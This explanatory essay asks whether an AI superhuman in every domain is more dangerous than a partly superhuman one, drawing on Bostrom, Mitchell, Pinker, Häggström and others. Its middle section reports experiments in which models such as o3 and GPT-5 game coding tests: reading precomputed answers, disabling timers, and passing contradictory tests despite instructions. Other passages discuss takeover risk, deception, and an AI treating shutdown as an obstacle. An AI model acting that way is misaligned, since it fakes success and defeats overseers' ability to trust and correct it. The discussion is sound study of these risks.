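# Whether an AI superhuman in every domain is more or less dangerous than one superhuman in only some

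## What it means to be superintelligent in every domain or in only some

Superintelligence usually means machine intelligence that far outperforms people, and it can be full or partial. A fully superintelligent system would greatly outperform the best humans in virtually every field, including social skill and practical wisdom, and nobody has built one. A partly superintelligent system is far ahead of people in one or a few fields and at or below their level in the rest. Chess programs have fit that description for decades.

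AI safety researchers disagree about whether an AI superhuman in every domain would be more dangerous than one superhuman in only some. Some think an AI that surpassed people in everything would also have better common sense and moral understanding, which would make it safer than one with a few superhuman skills and ordinary or poor judgement. Others reply that greater ability doesn't give an AI good goals. They argue that if a system has the wrong goals, each ability it gains makes it more dangerous, and that a good understanding of people is among the most useful abilities it could gain.

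### What the definitions include

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written shortly before 2000, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including "general wisdom and social skills". His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in John Sotos's *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), describes one that far surpasses human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest", without naming specific fields.

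Much of the dispute depends on what "general wisdom" means. In ordinary speech, a wise person foresees the consequences of an act and also cares about the right things. If the definition includes caring about the right things, a fully superintelligent system has good goals by definition. That settles the question of its safety but leaves open whether anyone can build one. If wisdom means only foresight, a system could have it in full and use it for any purpose. Bostrom's sentence ranks intellects by how smart they are, so wisdom as an ability seems the better reading. This reading also fits Bostrom (2006), *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, where he argued that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Thinking well about morals is an ability, and a system could have it without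 acting on its conclusions.

None of these definitions requires superiority in every domain. Bostrom writes "practically every" and "virtually all", and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "nearly all cognitive tasks". A still looser Bostrom definition, which Wilks (2019) quoted in a lecture at Gresham College, requires superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks explained that the definition specifies many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. But a system could meet this definition and still be a poor judge of right and wrong, and most people who expect full superintelligence to be safe would not count such a system as fully superintelligent.

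*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the most demanding definition of superintelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the level of a median human on most mental tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010. Without that limit, "human level" would keep rising as people's tools improved, and in the extreme case humans could match an ASI at any task by first building one.

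### The savant

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, calls a partly superintelligent system a "savant". He compares it with a superintelligence in two radar diagrams that plot performance in twenty domains. In these diagrams, the superintelligence exceeds the human level in 17 domains and the savant in two.

A capability profile lists a system's level of ability in each domain. Researchers call a profile "jagged" when the levels differ widely.

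Very different machines qualify as savants. A pocket calculator is one, as Sotos points out, and so is a program that predicts how proteins fold. Neither can do anything else. A general assistant with average human competence in most subjects and superhuman ability at breaking into computers would also be a savant. The argument about safety is mostly about machines like the assistant, since a calculator makes no judgements and so poses no danger from poor judgement.

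Another of Sotos's diagrams shows a savant working with a human operator. Their joint line is at or outside the circle everywhere, and well outside it on the savant's two spokes. Gaps in a machine's profile are therefore less reassuring than they look, because a person can fill them. Sotos builds on this point to give a formula for the risk. A savant in AI research might also soon gain the skills it lacks. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, describes the case of an AI that uses its strong AI research skills to build social skills for itself.

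### Breadth, height, autonomy and goals

Breadth is the number of domains in which a system is strong, and height is how strong it is in a given domain. Speed is sometimes a further advantage. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says that a machine may outdo people in generality, quality or speed. These all describe what a system can do, which is separate from how much it does without a human in charge and what goals it pursues.

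Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade autonomy on its own scale in *Position*, a paper on levels of AGI. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to AI as an agent, which plans and takes actions towards a goal on its own. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but nobody has to use them. A company could build a very broad system and let it only answer questions, or it could give a much narrower one control of a server.

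A system's goals should also be considered separately from its capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, such as what a system will tend to do, how readily it takes risks, and how well it fits human values, and calls for separate tests of propensities. Alignment, the match between what a system is disposed to pursue and what the people responsible for it intend or should want, belongs with the propensities. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If so, even a complete capability profile can't show whether a system is safe.

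### Why "superhuman" is hard to apply to a whole system

It is easy to say whether an AI is superhuman at one task with a clear winner. To judge a whole system, someone has to choose the tasks, choose the humans to compare it with, and decide how to combine the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains, which may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20 percent contains.

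Capability can also be uneven within a single domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence next to "holes" of high error, where a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It cites a field experiment with management consultants, whose work improved with AI on some realistic tasks and got worse on others that looked similar. An average across tasks would make the AI look like a good assistant and hide the tasks on which consultants would have done better without it.

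Ways of measuring capability start to fail above the human level. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines testers in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves. This method would have worked for decades but broken down in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Chess programs can be tested against one another instead, but medicine mostly has no equivalent. If a system found cancers no radiologist could see, it would be marked wrong unless somebody checked those patients again a year later. Manheim worries that people may not notice when a system becomes superhuman in such a domain.

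### Two attempts to measure breadth

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a grid with performance down one side and generality across the top. From the second performance level upwards, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is judged only against that of people fluent in English. The examples below are theirs and reflect the state of AI at the time.

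| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this cell is ASI) |

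Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. They do not specify what share counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high, though probably not all tasks. A general system rated "Competent" may therefore be superhuman at a handful of tasks, and the rating will not show which ones. To address this, they asked developers to publish the mix of levels for each model. They also warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter for safety, for example if it gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

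Later writers found the grid useful but too coarse. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, is typical. It credits the grid with making generality an explicit axis, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification and that there is no procedure for revising the benchmarks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objected that the grid has only two values for breadth, narrow and general, and used five instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes. That objection is serious for the present question because nearly everything of interest lies between narrow and general.

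*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures breadth more directly. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

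| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, meaning that it could not take in new information from recent experience and keep it. Its overall score is still 57 percent because the ten domain scores are added, which lets its strength in mathematics make up for the zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the domains together, on the grounds that an extreme deficiency in any one of them usually causes serious impairment in people. Multiplying the ten scores instead of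 adding them would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

The test also has a ceiling. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, and a program that proved a new theorem every night would get the same ten points. The score therefore measures the breadth of a system's abilities up to the human level, but not how far they exceed it, as a savant's do in some domains. Nor does it measure wisdom. The closest items on the list are common-sense knowledge and, under reasoning, "theory of mind", the attribution of beliefs and feelings to other people.

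Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer. Their ten faculties include social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and plotting where it falls on each faculty without combining the results into a total score. But they report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Tests are most lacking in roughly the areas where the two sides of the safety dispute disagree most, which are judgement and understanding of people.

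### How uneven the leading systems are

In 2026, leading models do better than experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Genewein and colleagues list achievements well beyond exam questions: a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (for the version with an external force), hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft repairs. They cite OpenAI for all three and don't name a model. They also list the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

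A list of feats includes only strengths, possibly from different systems, so it doesn't show how any one system performs across domains. Genewein and colleagues do not take the feats as evidence of full superintelligence, or even of AGI. They judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". They conclude that the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman at many of them, so a system that is only human-level at everything may never exist.

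It is harder to tell whether the low points are still current. The ten-domain scores end with a model from 2025 and may not describe its successors. One weakness does appear in both years. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and Burnell and colleagues note in 2026 that many current systems learn only during training or within the material in front of them. Low points can also disappear suddenly. The safety report describes how language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A safeguard that relied on that weakness would have failed when the instructions changed.

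### Bad goals, error and misuse

An AI system could cause a catastrophe because it has bad goals, because it makes a mistake, or because someone uses it to do harm. Being superhuman in more domains may increase some of these risks and reduce others, so they need to be analyzed separately.

The risk from bad goals is the chance that a system has them, *g*, multiplied by the chance that it then succeeds against whatever people do to stop it, *s*. The worst form of success is takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. People who expect breadth to make AI safer mostly talk about *g*, and their opponents mostly about *s*, which is one reason they often fail to address each other's arguments. To use invented figures, suppose a partly superintelligent agent has a 40 percent chance of having bad goals and, if it has them, a 1 percent chance of succeeding.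 The risk is 0.4 percent. If a fully superintelligent agent has only a 4 percent chance of having bad goals but would then succeed half the time, the risk is 2 percent, five times as high even though bad goals are a tenth as likely. Breadth lowers the risk from bad goals only if it reduces *g* by a larger factor than it increases *s*.

Error is harm from a system whose goals are acceptable but whose judgement or skill fails. The argument that breadth makes a system safer is most natural here, since common sense catches mistakes, though people also tend to give bigger jobs to a machine that makes fewer of them. Misuse is harm by people who use a system for their own ends. A broad system might recognise a murderous request and refuse it, but it might also supply every skill the murderer lacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang sort the dangers by who is behind them: rival states, terrorists, and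 AI systems that escape control. Most of what they fear from the states and the terrorists counts here as misuse.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues forecast how the balance of risks would shift as AI became more capable, though they had no measurements to support the forecast. They expected the risks from narrow systems at every level, and from general systems below the "Expert" level, to come mainly from what people do with AI. General systems that reached "Expert" would probably reduce the risk of botched tasks but cause mass job losses. They associated the top two levels of general ability with extreme danger from a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. These steps assume that a system improves in all domains together.

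## Whether a fully superintelligent AI would understand what people want

Many accounts of AI disaster start with a reasonable request. Someone asks a powerful machine for something sensible, and the machine does something monstrous that fits the words. Several critics think that only a lopsided mind could behave like this, one that is brilliant at engineering and hopeless at working out what a sentence means. A fully superintelligent system would be superhuman at both. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

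1. In a disaster by misunderstanding, an AI acts on a reading of its instructions that the people who gave them did not intend.
2. Working out what people mean by their words, in context, is a cognitive ability.
3. A fully superintelligent system greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every cognitive ability, including this one.
4. It would therefore know what people meant at least as well as a capable human assistant does.
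5. An AI that knows what people meant will do what they meant.
6. So a fully superintelligent system would not cause a disaster by misunderstanding, though a partly superintelligent one might.

The first four steps are mostly sound. The definition allows a few weaknesses, and reading intentions could be one of them, but an AI that could overcome human resistance would have to predict what people will do, which takes much of the same knowledge. Premise 5 is the problem because it concerns what a system is disposed to do, and a system's abilities don't guarantee any particular disposition.

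### Russell's climate machine and Mitchell's objection

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes an example from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In his example, a superintelligent system given the job of returning carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

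An AI told to bring carbon dioxide down to 280 parts per million could kill everyone because it misunderstood the instruction and thought its makers would be happy with that result. No competent assistant would make that mistake, and a fully superintelligent one certainly wouldn't. But the AI could also kill everyone without misunderstanding anything. Suppose it ranks plans only by how close they bring the concentration to the target, and how soon. It would score planting forests, building carbon-capture plants and killing everyone on that basis alone, and the deaths wouldn't lower the score. The AI may know that people would object, but this would affect its plans only because they might switch it off, which it would treat as an obstacle to work around. This second explanation better fits Russell's worry that people will put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are.

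Mitchell complains that the machine in the example lacks common sense, and she also doubts that anyone could insert an objective into a general intelligence. In her account, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest of it. A machine with general intelligence would develop its objectives along with its other qualities, through its place in human society, and "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper its pursuit of them. If she is right, premise 5 is true of any general AI, because whatever gives the AI understanding also gives it some concern for what people want. She presents this account as a belief and admits that she can't prove it. Con artists are a difficult case for her view, since they grew up in human society and have excellent social judgment, which they use to cheat people.

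She also suspects that superintelligence without human limitations is a myth. She borrows a question that Douglas Hofstadter asked in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. Hofstadter answered "perhaps not", because the part that thinks might have no access to the circuits that calculate. Language models had trouble with large sums, which slightly supports his answer, but a model that can write and run a program can do fast arithmetic, as a person can with a calculator.

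In 2019, four years before GPT-4, Mitchell expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". This is not a current forecast, but her argument about values doesn't depend on it. She returned to the difficulty of building general AI in a 2021 paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites that paper when discussing the belief that there is plenty of time to prepare.

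### Pinker and Loosemore

The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of how goals develop. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), part of which appeared in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he describes an AI that floods a town because its job is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that makes people happy by putting them on intravenous dopamine drips. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what people asked for. Pinker thinks only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter over its head, because intelligence includes interpreting a speaker's intentions in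 context and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

However, Pinker's own account of intelligence undermines premise 5. Earlier in the same piece he dismisses the fear that robots will want to dominate people, arguing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, an AI could understand what the townspeople want without wanting it for them. His remark about conflicting goals has the same problem, because a dam controller will weigh drowned people against the water level only if their lives are already among its goals. His point about the engineers still stands, but it concerns how carefully people test machines.

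Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues from logical consistency. The nanny is an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip despite their protests. Loosemore argues that any such AI would know its own reasoning is fallible, because its abstract concepts match things in the world only loosely, its probabilities may be wrong, and limited resources force it to cut its searches short. When the programmers tell it that the drip plan comes from a design error, it has good reason to think they are right. If it went ahead anyway, it would be treating its conclusions as beyond doubt while knowing that they aren't. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could contain that contradiction, and he says his argument assumes nothing about whether the AI shares human morals.

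He blames the nightmare scenarios on one kind of design, in which an AI reasons with explicit logical statements and tries to maximise a single number. His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints at once. The AI's motivation would work the same way, so no single badly worded goal could control its behaviour. He counts the world's seven billion people as working examples of this design. He also predicts that a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and rebuild itself along safer lines. Mitchell, by contrast, expects protection to come from a machine's upbringing in human society, and Pinker expects much of it to come from sensible engineers.

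### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

The main reply rejects premise 5 but accepts that the AI would understand what people want. It is often illustrated with a genie who knows exactly what the wisher meant and doesn't care. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine may well be aware of those problems, but they are "none of its concern" because its objective leaves them out.

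Loosemore's paper drew the same response from *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply defending Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Loosemore criticises. According to the reply, Yudkowsky expects the AI to listen to the protests, understand them, and see that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but to carry on because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because an AI can doubt any of its beliefs and still act on a goal that people wish it didn't have.

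An AI's goal can fail to reflect what the AI knows. In an example from Yudkowsky, which Loosemore quotes, engineers train a network to recognise smiling faces and use its output as the AI's measure of human happiness. The AI later fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Bill Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face. It surely could, but the score may not come from the part of the machine that can tell them apart. If the network rates tiny smileys highly, an AI that maximises the rating will make them, whatever else it knows.

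Engineers could tell the AI to check with them before acting. Yudkowsky worried that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since an AI that has to ask before acting shouldn't rewire anyone before asking. Yudkowsky seems to have in mind an AI that treats approval as a score to maximise, which gives it a reason to manufacture approval, while Loosemore seems to have in mind one that must follow a rule to ask before every action. Rewiring would break that rule, but only if the engineers have managed to specify what counts as a free answer, and they have to build in the rule before the AI is clever enough to help them word it.

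Russell's reply has limits too. It applies to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people specify, and he wants engineers to abandon that model. A language model learns from human text how people use words, and further training then rewards some of its outputs over others. Nobody writes its goals in code, so thought experiments about hand-written goals can't settle how it will behave.

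### What language models do when they understand the task

Pinker was broadly right about how AI would interpret ordinary requests. A current chatbot takes "kill the light" as a request to switch it off, which makes the idea of a literal-minded machine look dated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts modern models, which can describe which behaviour their designers dislike and why, with an older program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That program had no information about what the objects in the game represented, so it couldn't recognise that it was exploiting the score.

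METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found models that understood a task but cheated at it. It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3 wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring code had already calculated, and it disabled a step that the timer relied on. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

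The rate of cheating varied widely between sets of tasks. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. On one research task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR also tried adding different instructions to that task's prompt, running each version 20 times.

| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 first planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
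| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

Twenty runs are too few to rank the instructions, but none of the instructions stopped the cheating. METR acknowledges that a model might see such tasks as a game in which unusual solutions are part of the challenge, and on some tasks o3 reliably judged that its exploits were what the user wanted. The question about intentions came after o3 had made its plan, so its answer shows that it could recognise the mismatch, but not that it had done so beforehand.

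*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control (2026)* has evidence on whether AI agents understand what people want. It covers 467 episodes in which five models cheated on coding tasks where a test conflicted with the specification. In 454 of them (97 percent), two judges agreed that the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning as it worked. In about a third, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. These figures cover only episodes of cheating, so they don't show how often agents noticed the conflict and behaved honestly.

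Clearer instructions sometimes greatly reduce cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 76 percent of tasks in one set of realistic software problems, even though its instructions were to stop and report flawed tests. On a set of shorter problems, it cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest wording and 1 percent under the same strict wording. The loosest wording asked for code that followed the specification and passed every test, which was impossible, so some of that 92 percent may reflect confusion about which demand came first. Giving GPT-5 a way to abandon the task and call for a human also cut its cheating on another set of software problems from 54 percent to 9 percent. Better understanding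 alone doesn't easily explain that drop, because the option gave the model an acceptable alternative to passing the tests.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found a weak tendency for models to cheat more when they reason more, whereas more reasoning should reduce cheating if it were mostly carelessness. All six models cheated more often with high reasoning effort than with low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced cheating. Training had a clearer effect. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, cheated between 32 and 170 percent more often than its predecessor. Part of this increase may reflect the newer models' greater skill, because some of the earlier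 models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside three models for a cause of cheating. Using everyday stories that contained no cheating, they identified a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen, cheat less, which suggests that something besides comprehension drives the cheating. But when they reduced it further, Qwen began to interpret failing tests as passing. Motivation and understanding may therefore be harder to separate in these networks than the genie story implies, which slightly supports Mitchell's view.

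Models also don't always recognise what they are doing. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise (2026)* scored 20,428 broken promises in games by how much awareness of the deception the model's reasoning showed. For most models, the majority scored low. *Trilemma (2026)* found agents that made false statements at work after rationalising them as something other than deception. In cases like these, the model may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. A system with superhuman control of its own thinking might make fewer such lapses, so being superhuman in every domain could help here.

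By the common-sense argument, then, a fully superintelligent system is unlikely to cause a disaster by misreading instructions. In that respect it is safer than a savant with a poor grasp of language, but the argument does much less to reduce the risk from bad goals. Premise 5 would be defensible if it also required the AI to be disposed to act on what it knows people meant. The experiments give no reason to assume that this disposition comes with the knowledge, and they suggest that some training rewards models for ignoring what they know.

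## Whether greater understanding brings better values

An AI can know exactly what people want without wanting them to have it. Some philosophers argue that this would not be true of an AI far enough beyond human intelligence, because it would surpass us in moral understanding as well as in physics, and deep enough moral understanding changes what a mind wants. If they are right, a fully superintelligent system would have good values even if its makers had aimed at something else, and only a partly superintelligent one could be both highly intelligent and callous.

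If greater understanding gave an AI better values, that would improve safety far more than an end to misread instructions, because bad goals might become rare enough to make an AI superhuman in every domain less dangerous than one superhuman in only some, despite its greater power. Arguments that understanding improves values appeal to empathy, to moral facts, and to the ability to reflect on one's own goals.

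### Whether a mind that feels others' pain could be cruel

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012), a philosopher who hopes biotechnology will one day abolish suffering, thinks that a mind fully represents someone's pain only if it represents how the pain feels. This is his answer to an objection to any link between intelligence and kindness. Some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care, so benevolence looks like a personality trait that has little to do with intellect. Pearce replies that a sociopath's knowledge is incomplete, because a mind can represent the formal side of pain, such as its cause and what the person will do about it, without representing the feeling.

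Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which someone who sees another person cut a finger may feel pain too. Someone who felt every injury they caused would be very unlikely to hurt people for fun. "Full-spectrum superintelligence", Pearce's name for a mind with complete understanding of this kind, would extend this capacity to all sentient creatures and would not favour its own point of view. He regards selfishness as an intellectual error, the delusion that the world centres on oneself, and suggests that by this standard even ordinary people may be "quasi-sociopaths". He contrasts this mind with an unfeeling machine of enormous calculating power. Its makers could program it to turn all matter into bliss or into agony, and it would not understand the difference.

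However, AI companies are not trying to build Pearce's full-spectrum mind. He lists six things it would need, including unified experience of the world, a self, skill at reading other minds, and a sense of what matters. Only one of the six, the mathematical and rule-following ability that IQ tests measure, clearly improves as computers get faster. He considers digital computers "zombies" that experience nothing, and he puts his hopes in genetically enhanced people who use narrow AI as a tool. A digital AI that outdid the best humans at everything from physics to diplomacy would be superintelligent by the usual definitions, which don't require consciousness. By Pearce's standard it would still be a savant, so his argument gives no reason to expect it to be kind.

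*Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* is a web page that reprints the argument, and G Gordon Worley III objected to it in a 2019 comment there. Worley argued that people model others with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, which is why another person's injury can hurt to watch. A superintelligence might predict people by some other method, and then it would have no reason to feel anything, just as a poker program can estimate how often an opponent bluffs without getting nervous. The site's author replied that an unfeeling AI could take over the world, but that it wouldn't be full-spectrum, because it wouldn't understand every subjective point of view. This reply defends Pearce's claim by limiting it to minds that feel, and the site's author accepts that it gives no reason to stop worrying about minds that don't.

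An AI that felt our pain would have a reason to avoid causing it, but a strong enough competing goal could override that reason, as happens when people run marathons or agree to surgery. The AI might also find a way to dull the feeling. Pearce would answer that a mind without egocentric bias would weigh everyone's wellbeing impartially. The site supports this with a theory of personal identity on which people are not separate subjects of experience. That theory is disputed, and without it or some other argument for impartiality, a mind could know how everyone feels and still give some of them very little weight.

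Pearce also concedes that a benevolent superintelligence need not be friendly to humans in particular, since it would have no more reason to favour them than to favour "Aryans". He finds it unclear why such a mind would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue in their present form, and suggests that it might rebuild each of us as "a blissful smart angel". Elsewhere he warns that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, because compassionate people who want above all to prevent suffering might decide to end life. His warning is about humans with access to bioweapons or AI, but a mind that felt all the suffering in the world might come to the same conclusion.

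### Whether moral facts would motivate a superior reasoner

A different argument starts from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, moral truths resemble mathematical ones, so a better moral reasoner should be able to discover more of them, just as a better mathematician can prove more theorems.

Moral realism alone doesn't make an AI safe. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, says the argument also needs what he calls moral cognitivism and moral internalism, and he names the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even all three aren't enough unless morality turns out to favour human survival.

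| What has to be true | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Moral facts exist independently of anyone's goals (realism) | A superior reasoner has nothing to discover |
| Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (cognitivism, as Häggström uses the word) | An AI could be superb at science and remain ignorant of morality |
| Learning them compels the agent to act on them (internalism) | An AI could write the best book on ethics ever and ignore it |
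| They favour the survival of humanity | An AI could do the right thing and wipe us out |

All four conditions must hold for moral facts to protect humanity in this way, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition had an even chance of being true, given that the ones above it were true, the chance of all four holding would be only about 6 percent. The even chances are invented, and a convinced moral realist would put them higher.

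Internalism is probably the condition people most often assume without noticing. Häggström imagines an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, and which works out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments. It could accept this as a fact and kill them anyway, because it cares only about Go. The example shows how an AI might behave if internalism were false, but it doesn't prove that internalism is false. An internalist can reply that a real moral truth, fully understood, would motivate the AI even though a rule in an old book doesn't.

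*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) contrasts Kant, who thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, with Hume, who denied this. The paper refers to the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 discussion of the singularity. Chalmers reasoned that if Kant is right, and if intelligence and rationality go together, then a rapid growth in machine intelligence would bring an equally rapid growth in morality. But he saw that this inference would fail if intelligence and rationality do not go together, or if Kant meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a very intelligent machine could lack. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view, though he wasn't certain.

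He also pointed out that if Kant is right and intelligence shapes values, people will find it harder to control what later, cleverer systems care about. *Against Coercion* (2026) accepts this consequence. It argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to, and that this kind of alignment is the opposite of control. It also stresses that agents can break moral rules, unlike physical laws, since otherwise praise and blame would make no sense. But an AI that can break moral rules might do so, which makes "will adopt" too strong.

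An AI that acted on the moral facts might still be dangerous to humans, depending on what those facts require. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure and suffering matter. If that theory were true and an AI acted on it, the AI would have strong reason to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that arrangement, so the AI would replace us. Bostrom suggested that if people could still choose the AI's values, they could compromise by keeping the Milky Way for humanity and having the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. Müller and Cannon, who are far more optimistic about machine ethics, also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't endorse that view,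 and they add that extinction need not involve harming anyone.

### Human experts as a test case

Humans differ considerably in intelligence and moral knowledge, so comparing them is a rough test of whether either improves behaviour. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong began his case against the idea that they do with a list of famous scientists and mathematicians. Darwin was very humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Armstrong calls the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral. A few did worse, including the physicist and Nazi Philipp Lenard; Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme; and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with letter bombs.

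The list makes it hard to believe that scientific brilliance guarantees decency, but it is a poor test of the claim about moral understanding. These people excelled at physics, engineering or mathematics, so in this dispute's terms they were savants. Moral philosophers would be a fairer test. If moral knowledge motivates by itself, they should keep their promises and help strangers more often than equally clever colleagues in other departments. Finding that they behave no better would count against a strong form of internalism, though an ethicist's appetites and weak will might block a motive that an AI would act on. If they do behave better, it might only be because ethics attracts kind people.

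Häggström notes that philosophers disagree sharply about realism, cognitivism and internalism. So the people who have studied moral reasoning most closely haven't agreed on whether there are moral facts to find, which is quite unlike the situation in mathematics. A realist can say that the subject is too hard for human minds and that a superintelligence would settle it. That may be right, but then the human record provides no evidence that greater ability makes minds agree about morality.

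### The orthogonality thesis

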